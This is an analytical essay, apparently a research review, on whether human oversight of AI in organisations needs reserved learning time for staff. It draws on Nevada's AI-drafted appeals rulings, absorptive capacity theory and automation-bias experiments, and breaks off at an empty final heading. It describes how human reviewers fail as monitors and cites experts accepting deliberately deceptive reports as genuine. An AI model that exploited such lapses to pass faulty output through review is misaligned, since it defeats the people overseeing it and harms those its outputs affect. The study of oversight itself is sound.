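# Does effective oversight of AI in organisations require slack time for staff learning?

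## The question and the terms it turns on

Human oversight of an AI system means that people deliberately monitor the system and can step in to reduce harm. Organisations that use AI commonly promise this oversight. The system drafts, scores or recommends, and a person employed as an overseer checks the result and approves or rejects it. How much protection this gives depends partly on what the overseer knows, and overseers need time to build that knowledge and keep it current. Many organisations leave little time for this in the working day. The question is whether they can still expect their overseers to catch what goes wrong.

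Unemployment appeals in Nevada are an example of this arrangement. A claimant who disputes a benefit decision gets a hearing before a referee, who is a state employee. The state's employment department has rolled out a tool, built on Google's AI, that reads the hearing transcript, applies Nevada law and drafts the ruling, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent that is hostile to the tool. The referee checks the draft and the sections of law it cites, then issues the final decision. A project description published by NASCIO (2025), the association of US state chief information officers, calls this human check "fundamental" and reports a cut in response time of up to 75%.

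Officials have given different figures for how long the check takes. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), a state IT official said drafting takes two minutes and checking three to five, adding that referees sat through the hearing and so "know what they're looking for". In a later Nevada Independent article, reprinted by Carson Now, an agency spokesperson said review can add 10 to 30 minutes. Checking ten drafts would take 30 to 50 minutes by the first estimate and 100 minutes to five hours by the second. State senator Skip Daly doubted that the care would last, saying, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

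The referee's approval is useful only if they would have withheld it from a bad draft. Suppose the tool drafts 200 rulings in a month, ten of which would wrongly cost a claimant money. A careful referee finds and corrects eight of the ten, while a careless one signs everything. The careful referee has approved 192 drafts unchanged, or 96%, and the careless one 100%, so they look similar in the office's statistics. Yet the careful referee lets through two wrong rulings and the careless one ten. Their detection rates, the share of faulty outputs that an overseer catches among those checked, are 80% and zero.

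Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, also warn that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be ceremonial. They use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently. They want organisations to test whether reviewers can judge independently instead of counting completed reviews, for example by measuring how many planted errors reviewers find.

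### What counts as effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, provides a working definition. It describes human oversight as a deliberate activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. Because this definition is based on results, an office can have a rota of reviewers and a complete set of signatures and still have ineffective oversight.

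Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In Nevada, a referee would write the ruling unaided if the tool could make nothing of a transcript.
- Error detection: a person identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it. The referee notices that a fluent, complete draft rests on the wrong section of the law.
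- Synergy: a person overrides the faulty outputs and trusts the sound ones, up to the point where human and AI together do better than either alone.

Synergy is harder to achieve than error detection because overseers also introduce mistakes. Suppose the careful referee corrects eight faulty drafts but also wrongly changes five sound ones. The detection rate is still 80%, but seven wrong rulings go out instead of two. Ten would go out with no check, so the referee has reduced wrong rulings by only 30%. A referee needs to know the law to avoid both missing errors and introducing them, and needs some sense of where the tool tends to go wrong to judge where to look most closely.

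In the framework, effective oversight depends on a combination of human, technical and organisational factors. The human factors are the overseers' knowledge, skills, motivation and behaviour. The technical factors are the reliability of the model and the design of the interface, including any warnings and measures of uncertainty it displays. The organisational factors cover the work environment, clear responsibilities, and "the available time and resources". The framework's radiology example lists the time allocated to reviewing AI outputs among the features of the organisation.

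That entry concerns time for looking at outputs. Time for learning to judge them comes up separately, in a passage where the authors describe as a central dilemma that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. They conclude that sustaining oversight takes deliberate investment in training and in maintaining overseers' abilities over the long term, but they leave open where that time and money should go. The seminar's own report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, makes a similar split, with training and workload under human factors and time requirements under contextual considerations. The two headings overlap, since training takes up working time.

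Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed a stricter test of the individual overseer, summarised in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). Under this test, an overseer is effective if and only if they have the means to intervene (causal power), know enough to recognise a risk and deal with it (epistemic access), can control their own conduct, which fatigue can prevent (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Learning mainly affects epistemic access. A referee who knows benefits law perfectly but has no authority to reject a draft would still fail the test.

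The EU's AI Act puts part of this into law. According to a legal talk in the Dagstuhl report, an organisation that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

### Checking time, learning time and slack

Discussions of "giving people time" to oversee AI tend to run together several things that an organisation pays for separately and can cut separately.

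Checking time is the working time people spend examining particular AI outputs. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. AI can increase the need for checking time even while it speeds up other work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software work across 718 firms and found that adopting AI coding agents raised the number of pull requests (bundles of changed code that programmers submit for review) by 23%, and that review times also rose.

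Learning time is working time spent on training, practice or experiment, with no output due from it. For example, a referee might spend a morning writing rulings unaided from old transcripts and comparing them with the decisions colleagues issued, which doesn't get any claimant an answer sooner. Someone who looks up an unfamiliar rule while checking a live draft also learns something, but that counts as checking time because a ruling is due at the end of it.

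Organisational slack is the resources, including staff time, that an organisation has beyond what it needs for its current output. An appeals office that employs ten referees when its caseload needs nine has one referee's worth of slack. Managers can use that slack to absorb a sudden rise in appeals, use it to give staff time to study, or remove it by abolishing the post.

Learning time and slack overlap but are not the same. If referees must complete a two-day course before they may sign rulings, those two days are learning time, but they need not be slack, because the office has counted them as part of the time it takes to produce rulings and cannot move them to the backlog when appeals pile up. An hour when no appeals are waiting and the referee sits idle is slack, even if the referee learns nothing. "Slack time for learning" refers to the overlap, meaning hours that are not needed for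 today's output and that staff spend getting better at the work.

### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that effective oversight requires slack time for learning can mean that slack time is necessary, that it is sufficient, or only that it helps. Different evidence counts for and against each reading.

Slack is necessary in the strict sense if oversight cannot be effective without it. One clear case of an organisation with no spare hours whose overseers still keep a high detection rate, year after year, would refute that claim. "Necessary" also has a weaker, practical sense, in which other arrangements are conceivable but no feasible one works as well. People who argue for learning time on safety grounds usually need to show only that it is necessary in the practical sense.

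If slack is sufficient, providing it guarantees effective oversight. Few people would defend this claim explicitly, because the other conditions that Sterz and colleagues list can fail however much time staff have. Organisations still rely on it in practice whenever they answer doubts about their oversight by pointing to a training budget.

"Slack helps" means that overseers who have slack catch more errors on average, other things being equal, than overseers who do not. Because this is a claim about averages, one counterexample does not refute it, and testing it requires comparing groups and estimating the size of the difference. An extra afternoon a month that raised the detection rate from 80% to 81% would help, but a manager could reasonably decide to use the afternoon for something else, such as more checking.

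### The argument in four premises

The case for the practical kind of necessity rests on four premises.

1. Overseers catch errors only if they know the subject and the system.
2. People gain and keep that knowledge by practice, which AI use tends to remove.
3. Practice takes working time, and that time goes to other work unless the organisation reserves it.
4. No other arrangement does the job as well.

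If all four hold, an organisation that wants effective oversight has to reserve working time for its overseers to learn.

Premise 1 concerns two kinds of knowledge. The Nevada referee needs to know unemployment law and the facts of the hearing, and also how the drafting tool fails. Gaube and colleagues break the monitoring part of the job into steps that show where each kind is needed: the signs of trouble have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Poor training can keep the overseer from noticing the signs, and experience shapes how the overseer interprets them. Organisations have a parallel ability, called absorptive capacity, to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. Software firms already seem to act on something like premise 1. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that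 in the November 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's study, people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. Familiarity may be harder to gain when a machine wrote the code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

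The loss of practice in premise 2 can affect skill in two ways. A referee who wrote rulings for fifteen years and now only approves them may slowly lose the ability, which is skill decay. A referee who joined after the tool arrived may never acquire it, which is a failure of skill formation. Both can happen when staff mostly check work they would once have done themselves. Woodruff cites Chen and Stratton's estimates that after firms adopted coding agents, labour spent writing code fell by 22.7% and labour spent reviewing it rose by 43.4%. Much of what remains unsettled about premise 2 is whether reviewing gives people enough practice to stay competent.

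Premise 3 is a claim about management, that time for learning tends to disappear unless it is protected. Learning has no deadline and a queue of appeals does, so in a busy week staff work on the appeals. Research on organisational slack examines when spare resources are worthwhile and when they are wasteful, but the premise does not depend on that question.

Premise 4 turns the claim that slack time helps oversight into the claim that it is necessary, and it is the premise with the most alternatives to rule out. An organisation might hire specialists who keep up their skills elsewhere, plant test errors to keep reviewers alert, or hand the checking to other software. *The End of Code Review (2026)* takes the last option furthest, arguing that coding agents have made human review redundant and that compulsory human inspection gives only "the appearance of assurance".

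The argument for necessity fails if any one premise is false, but the consequences differ depending on which one it is. If ordinary work with AI gives people all the practice they need, there is no reason to set hours aside for it. If only premise 4 is false, learning time could still be worth having as one safeguard among several. If all four are true, they establish only a need for reserved learning time, which a compulsory course might supply without any slack. The case for slack must also show that overseers need hours whose use nobody has fixed in advance, for instance to follow up an odd output or to try the tool on cases where they suspect it is weak.

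## Absorptive capacity and the ability to judge outside knowledge

Premise 1 holds that overseers catch errors only if they know the subject and the system. The best-known theory behind it comes from research on innovation. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) tries to explain how well firms use ideas from outside, such as the findings of universities, suppliers and competitors. It argues that people judge new knowledge using related knowledge they already have. AI output also reaches an overseer from outside, so the theory may apply to oversight.

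### What people must already know

Cohen and Levinthal use the term "absorptive capacity" for an ability that serves commercial ends. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity*, distinguish three capabilities: recognising the value of outside knowledge, taking it in and using it. An appeals office, for example, might recognise that a new court decision matters and still fail to change how it writes rulings. All three capabilities depend on prior related knowledge, which ranges from basic skills and a shared vocabulary to the latest developments in a field.

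The argument begins with individual memory. People store new information by linking it to concepts they already hold, so those who know more about a subject learn more from reading about it. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study by John Anderson, Robert Farrell and Ron Sauers, who compared students learning LISP as their first programming language with students who already knew Pascal. The Pascal students learned LISP much more effectively, partly because they better understood various programming concepts. In a study by Peter Pirolli and Anderson, almost all the students wrote new programs by analogy with examples, and their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked.

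Learning is cumulative. Each thing a person learns makes related things easier to learn, but an unfamiliar field stays difficult, and expertise changes only in small steps.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that learning depends on the intensity of effort, so brief exposure is not enough. They draw on the psychologist Harry Harlow, who suggested that if people stop practising one type of problem before they have reliably learned it, little carries over to the next type. By that reasoning, a referee who attends a one-hour briefing on a drafting tool but never practises on faulty drafts will gain little from the briefing.

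Later research supports the general claim about prior knowledge. Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, list eleven empirical studies in its favour. They also cite Reagans and McEvily, who found that people absorb knowledge more easily when they already share some expertise, training or background.

### By-product or separate effort

Firms often build absorptive capacity without setting out to. Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence that firms doing their own research and development (R&D) make better use of other people's research, and that firms with production experience are quicker to see the value of new manufacturing methods. Similarly, writing rulings all year keeps a referee up to date with benefits law.

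Checking AI output can also teach people. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a company where data analysts and service technicians worked together on unusual pump readings that an AI system had flagged. The technicians learned more about data analysis, and the analysts learned more about the pumps. If all oversight worked this way, premise 3 would be much weaker, because staff would learn during the time they spent checking.

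Cohen and Levinthal expected learning as a by-product of other work to be enough only when the knowledge a firm needs is close to what it already does. Unrelated knowledge takes a separate effort. They thought firms might be reluctant to make it, since the benefits are intangible and technical staff produce less while they learn. An appeals office could face both situations. Hearing appeals and writing rulings teaches referees benefits law but not how a language model goes wrong. They could learn that from faulty drafts if they recognised the faults. The pump technicians had data analysts to learn from, but a referee checking drafts alone has no such colleague.

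Putting the effort off makes catching up harder, because later learning builds on earlier learning. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and never catches up. The firm misses the signals that would show how important the field has become, so it sees no reason to invest. For example, a number of firms left the calculator industry when it moved from electromechanical to electronic machines.

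The theory implies that a firm needs some absorptive capacity before it can tell what absorptive capacity is worth. An office that oversees AI could have a similar problem. If its staff cannot recognise faulty drafts, they will report few faults, and managers may conclude that nobody needs more training.

### Gatekeepers and bought-in expertise

An organisation could try to save staff time by having only a few people do the learning. Cohen and Levinthal discuss such "gatekeepers", who follow developments outside the organisation and translate them into terms colleagues can use. In an appeals office, one referee might study the drafting tool and send round a page of its known faults each month, so the others need not do the same research.

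Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a small set of gatekeepers would always be enough, because the people they inform need background knowledge too. For example, a warning in the monthly page that the tool confuses misconduct with poor performance would help only referees who know the legal difference. The further the gatekeeper's expertise is from everyone else's, the more background the group needs.

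Relying on gatekeepers is even harder when change is rapid and unpredictable, because nobody can say in advance who will need which information. Cohen and Levinthal therefore recommend exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside knowledge. Van den Bosch and colleagues add that firms in stable fields tend to centralise the gatekeeping role. This makes internal communication efficient, but over time it tends to narrow the firm's knowledge and leave it with low absorptive capacity. AI tools that vendors revise every few months look more like a turbulent field than a stable one. If so, many overseers should get learning time, rather than one resident expert, although this is an inference from the theory and not a measured result.

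Hiring also has limits, because much of the knowledge needed to use outside ideas is specific to one firm and people acquire it only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite research by Denis Lee and Thomas Allen, who found considerable delays before new technical staff were integrated. Specialists brought in to check AI output would probably also need time to learn the organisation's rules and history.

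### How well the theory holds up

Cohen and Levinthal tested their ideas on 1,719 business units in 318 American manufacturing firms, using data on R&D spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of R&D managers. They could not observe absorptive capacity directly. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. They assumed that basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because it is less tailored to a firm's needs.

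The results mostly fitted the prediction. In one of the three estimates, each extra point of relevance on a seven-point scale was associated with R&D spending that was higher by 0.189% of sales for a basic science and lower by 0.080% of sales for an applied one. The difference between basic and applied sciences was statistically significant in all three estimates. Computer science was an exception, an applied field whose results looked more like those of a basic one. The paper suggests that the field's rapid pace made it harder to keep up with. The test shows that firms spend as though learning required prior investment, but it does not show whether the firms that spent more were also better judges of outside knowledge.

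*Absorptive capacity* (Zahra and George, 2002) divides the concept into potential capacity, which covers acquiring and assimilating knowledge, and realised capacity, which covers transforming and exploiting it. A firm can have plenty of potential capacity but little realised capacity.

Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues (2008), in *Absorptive Capacity*, followed an internet company of about 200 employees that recognised useful outside knowledge but did not immediately use it. The company bought ten other IT companies in three years and found that one of them was better at managing existing customers. The training manager wanted to adopt that company's methods, while the sales manager defended the existing emphasis on cold calling. The company changed its sales procedures only after the training manager had won over senior management, and the sales manager left. *Absorptive Capacity* concluded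 that appreciating outside knowledge depended on internal knowledge and interests, while using it depended on old debates and internal politics.

Overseers can face the same gap. A referee who spots the wrong section of law in a draft has potential absorptive capacity, but the claimant benefits only if the referee can get the ruling changed. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective overseer come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The paper covers the system's technical design and the overseer's working environment as well as individual factors, whereas Premise 1 concerns only what the overseer knows.

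The main criticism is that researchers use "absorptive capacity" too loosely. Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006), in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, examined 289 papers from 14 journals and concluded that the concept had become reified. Volberda and colleagues explain this to mean that researchers take the concept for granted without specifying its assumptions. According to Easterby-Smith and colleagues, only 64 of the 289 papers discussed the concept fully, and four made a significant attempt to extend it.

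The usual measures of absorptive capacity are also indirect. Researchers have used patent counts and R&D spending as a share of sales, but an appeals office has neither. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe a study of the computer modem industry that used R&D spending and found that product development improved with absorptive capacity up to a point, then worsened. Volberda and colleagues add that little is known about how staff turnover affects absorptive capacity, which would help an employer decide whom to train. Saying that an office oversees AI badly because it lacks absorptive capacity explains very little unless we specify which knowledge is missing and who needs it.

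### AI as a second channel of learning

Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, argues that the theory has a further gap because it assumes that only people learn. He reviewed earlier research and then conducted 40 interviews, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes, with technical and business staff at eight "AI-first" firms in Italy, which treat AI as a core asset and a strategic priority. All eight had fewer than 250 employees and both used AI and supplied it to others. Their work included medical diagnostics, credit scoring and content generation.

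People learn by association, so they tend to stay close to what they already know. Pedota describes AI as a second channel that finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data and can connect distant fields. AI improves with the volume, variety and quality of the data a firm has collected, and does not depend on prior knowledge of the subject in the way human learning does. It can also capture some tacit knowledge, which people struggle to put into words. One interviewee gave the example of an experienced production director whose expertise becomes an asset of the company once combined with an AI tool.

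Pedota concludes that firms using AI still need at least as much human knowledge as before. His interviewees described models that go wrong when a market or a company's processes change, and one chief technology officer said the time for caution was when the company "begins to trust that algorithm". To cope with this, firms need what Pedota calls cognitive duality, the ability to combine knowledge of the subject with knowledge of AI. Subject experts notice odd results and changed conditions, while AI specialists know what the model can do and how to adjust it. These are usually different people, so they have to work closely together.

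This matches the two kinds of knowledge in premise 1, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The interviewees were mostly managers and technical leaders at companies that sell AI, and the study did not count the errors anyone caught. Pedota leaves measuring cognitive duality to later research and warns that the findings may not apply in other settings, such as very large firms. He also reports that users can learn from a model that partly explains its decisions. A well-designed tool might therefore let staff do some of the necessary learning while they check its output.

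### From spotting good ideas to catching errors

Overseers, like firms looking for innovations, have to evaluate something they did not produce, although they want to recognise what is wrong rather than what is valuable. The need for prior knowledge applies to oversight most clearly when the output shows no sign of the fault.

Software has faults of this kind. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) cites developers who accepted fewer than 44% of an AI's code suggestions. The developers said that models did not use important unwritten knowledge about a codebase and missed requirements for new code to keep working with older systems.

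Suppose a billing company asks a coding agent to tidy up the function that writes dates on invoices. The agent replaces 03/04/2026 with the international format, 2026-04-03. The new code is shorter and passes all 250 of the company's tests. However, three of the company's 400 customers run old accounting software that reads only the old format, and no test or document covers this. A programmer who has dealt with those customers would reject the change within seconds, while a capable programmer who joined last month could study it for an hour and find nothing wrong. More time to check the code would not help the newcomer, who doesn't know about the customers' software.

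Checking other outputs takes much less knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal's model allows for this. In the extreme case, where a firm can assimilate outside knowledge without any specialised expertise, its own R&D has no effect on its absorptive capacity.

Suppose an AI system drafts a month's rota for 60 hospital nurses. The hospital's rules limit nurses to 48 hours a week, give them at least 11 hours off between shifts, and require at least five nurses on every shift. A programmer has written a test that checks all three rules. The clerk who runs it could not have written it and knows nothing about nursing. But the test lists every place where the draft breaks a rule, so the clerk can catch these faults as well as any expert and send the rota back.

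Now suppose the draft also leaves three night shifts staffed entirely by newly qualified nurses. No rule forbids that, so the test passes those shifts and the clerk catches only nine of the twelve faults. A ward manager would probably see the other three. Once the manager points them out, the programmer can add a rule and the clerk will catch such shifts next month. With the test, fewer people need to know about nursing, but somebody still has to know enough to write and update the rules. Automated checks like this could replace some of the overseers' learning time.

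Many tasks need both kinds of check. Almost anyone can look up whether a section of law cited in a Nevada draft exists, but only someone who knows unemployment law can judge whether it applies to the case.

Misses also matter more in oversight than in innovation. A firm can prosper by adopting a few good outside ideas and overlooking many others, but an overseer who catches only a few bad rulings has failed the people affected by the rest. A level of knowledge that is good enough for innovation may therefore be too low for oversight.

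Even experts may fail to detect deceptive information. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in investigations that use public sources, cites a test in which expert reviewers judged deliberately deceptive reports on cyber threats to be genuine as often as authentic ones. The sample was only ten, so this is weak evidence that expertise is not sufficient.

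Premise 1 therefore needs narrowing to the errors that no available test would reveal, which overseers can catch only if they know the subject and the system. These may be a small share of the errors in the nurses' rota but most of the errors in a legal ruling.

### The missing measurement

A short search of preprints and the wider web found no study that measured how absorptive capacity relates to the quality of AI oversight. Research that applies the concept to AI tends to be about adoption. *Getting serious with AI*, a master's thesis from the University of Gothenburg, is based on 26 interviews with people who had taken an AI course for managers. It found that they used "playful testing" to get their organisations to use AI more, but this doesn't show whether anyone caught more errors. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* lists the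 minimum familiarity with language models that an overseer needs as an open question.

Planted errors, the test that Kasneci and Kasneci suggest, could measure the oversight side. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes that an organisation plant errors of one chosen class in cases it has already verified, and count the sound outputs that reviewers wrongly reject as well as the errors they miss. Without the second count, a reviewer who rejected everything would appear perfect. A standard formula combines the two into one score for how well reviewers tell faulty outputs from sound ones:

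d′ = z(1 − α) + z(1 − ε)

Here α is the share of sound outputs that reviewers wrongly reject, and 1 − ε is their detection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve. A score of zero means reviewers do no better than chance.

In the paper's illustration, which is not field data, an organisation catches 50.0% of errors without its automated checker and 91.1% with it, wrongly rejecting 5% of sound outputs in both cases. Its score without the checker is about 1.64, since z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.50) is zero. With the checker, z(0.911) adds about 1.35, for a score of 2.99. The unaided score is the one that matters for premise 1, because a good automated checker can hide that the people know very little.

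Researchers could test premise 1 by collecting unaided scores from several dozen organisations that do similar work. They would need separate measures of how well the reviewers know the subject and how well they know the tool. If reviewers who knew little scored as high as those who knew a lot, the premise would be false for that class of error.

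## Time to check an output

A simpler explanation for missed errors is that overseers don't have enough time to check. A referee who knows benefits law well can still sign a bad ruling when 40 drafts are due by five o'clock. If haste is the main cause, an organisation should cut caseloads or allow more minutes per output, and hours reserved for learning would do little. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops had about 15 seconds per answer, which was plainly too little time to check. Researchers can test this explanation by giving the same people longer to check and measuring whether they catch more errors.

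### How automation bias works

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. It produces omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice. For example, if a tool flags late appeals, a referee makes an omission error by hearing a late appeal because the tool did not flag it, and a commission error by dismissing an appeal that was on time because the tool marked it late.

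One cause is that people look less hard for other information when they are given a ready answer, as Linda Skitka and colleagues argued in a passage that *Black Box Warning* quotes. Another is anchoring, in which the first figure or answer people see pulls their own judgement towards it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an AI recommendation works as an anchor. People adjust away from it by thinking, and they stop sooner when they are in a hurry.

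The effort of checking also matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a reviewer who skims as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, and cites research in which people engaged more when verification took less effort or when errors seemed more consequential. By that reasoning, a reliable tool discourages checking. If one draft in 20 is faulty and a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer spends on average 200 minutes checking for each faulty draft. If the tool improves so that one draft in 100 is faulty, the figure rises to 1,000 minutes.

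Better design can reduce the time it takes to check an output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that cited sources make an answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. For a referee, a link to the relevant section of law would probably help more than another paragraph of fluent reasoning.

According to reviews of the field, workload adds to the problem. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. The experimental evidence is less consistent. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants using software that issues alerts about prescriptions made both omission and commission errors, but neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed how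 often they made them.

### What a countdown changes

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked unaided. After a two-week break, they judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the tumour content that direct DNA sequencing requires.

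The AI improved the experts' estimates on average. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold followed wrong advice to the other side. In 29 others, the AI's advice corrected a mistake. The 7% is based on all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher.

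Time pressure did not change how often this happened: there were 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting errors were larger, however. In the overturned cases, the average distance from the true percentage was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. The experts also leaned further towards the AI, on a measure that compares each final estimate with the expert's own earlier one and with the AI's:

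weight on AI = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. Across all the images, the average score rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown, a statistically significant difference. The finding about larger errors is weaker, because it compares two sets of only 19 cases and the researchers did not test it for significance. No group judged the images twice without AI, so some answers may have changed because of ordinary variation between sittings.

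Time pressure had a clearer effect on how often people accepted bad advice in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment. Its 316 online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through lists of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw timers, including one with a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle.

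When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people followed 59% of the wrong or second-best advice with timers, compared with 41% without them. The timers also cut the average answer time from 76 seconds to 41. Accuracy, with half a point given for a second-best medicine, fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, because people who follow an AI that is usually right will usually be right too. A manager who tracked only speed and accuracy would see nearly twice the output with almost no loss of accuracy, and would not notice that staff had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

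The timers reduced accuracy much more among participants without AI, from 0.66 to 0.51. *The PERFORM Study* found a similar drop among doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology, whose unaided accuracy on clinical scenarios fell from 73.2% to 49.6% under time constraints. This matters for oversight because a hurried overseer's own judgement is a less reliable check on the AI's.

Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, with 159 participants, hints that haste can become a habit. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After a timed block, they kept up much the same pace in blocks without one. If that also happens at work, giving rushed overseers more time may not be enough to restore careful checking, although a 20-minute puzzle session is weak evidence about habits formed over months.

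In two later experiments, haste had less effect on whether people accepted wrong advice. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and could change their answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answers on 17.7% of trials after two seconds and 14.8% after ten, so they did rely on the system more when they had less time to look.

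Participants did not accept significantly more of the system's errors in the two-second condition than in the ten-second condition. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level with two seconds and by 31% with ten. The researchers had predicted a larger fall in the two-second condition, but each participant saw only two system errors per condition, too few to settle the question. The faces also disappeared before the verdict appeared, so participants could not look at them again to check it.

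Shaw and Nave, in *Tri-System Theory of Cognition*, gave 485 people reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer, along with a chatbot they could consult. The researchers set the chatbot to give the right answer on some problems and the tempting one on others. When people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, those with unlimited time followed it 74.6% of the time and those with 30 seconds followed it 72.3% of the time. Participants with unlimited time still did better overall, solving 51.9% of the problems for which the chatbot was available, against 38.9% for those with 30 seconds. The researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong, which may explain part of that difference.

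Another experiment by Shaw and Nave varied incentives and feedback instead of time. They paid some of its 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. People can learn from feedback on their answers, but the experiment combined feedback with money, so we can't separate their effects.

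Of these four sets of experiments, only the alien puzzles show a clear increase in how often hurried people accept bad advice. All four created time pressure with short countdowns or viewing times rather than by varying the caseload, which is the source of pressure for most overseers. Rosbach and colleagues make the same point about pathologists, whose deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting rather than a time limit on each one.

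### Wrong marks in plain view

People can also fail to correct an error even when checking takes very little time or expertise. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list stating which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The list showed either four correct answers, which made the fair mark 8 and the proposal too harsh, or one, which made the fair mark 2 and the proposal too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposal to a human colleague or an AI system, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

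The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the proposed 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points. Among the 677 teachers who saw the harsh proposal, the average gap was about 1.4 points when the proposal was labelled as human, and the AI label widened it by 0.30 points, or 22%. That estimate adjusts for differences between teachers, such as age, subject and county. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

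Among the 662 teachers who saw the lenient proposal, the label made no significant difference, with an average gap of 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label. Teachers therefore deferred more to the AI than to the human only when the proposal was strict. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou explains that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence".

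The data only partly support this explanation. Perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect in the harsh case, but the researchers asked about ability only after the teachers had given their marks. The paper is also inconsistent about ability. It reports in one place that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both cases, and in another that they rated graders labelled as AI as more able in the harsh case.

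Teachers stayed well short of the fair mark even when they believed a colleague had proposed the 5, so most of the gap had nothing to do with AI. Anchoring probably explains some of the gap, and some may have been deliberate, since several teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they grade.

Teachers in the experiment by Goulas and colleagues could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers on the list, so they should not have needed more time or deeper knowledge of the subject. The experiment doesn't show that time is irrelevant, because the researchers did not vary it. They say that time pressure and fatigue could make people either more deferential or more independent. Some teachers may also have hurried through the online survey, since the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity.

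The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, worked in the humanities or rated themselves highly on technology. The effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching. Some of the differences between groups are uncertain, but the results give no reason to think that general confidence with technology makes someone a better overseer. Goulas and colleagues are developing a course that shows teachers how their judgement tends to go wrong.

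### Long checks that miss the fault

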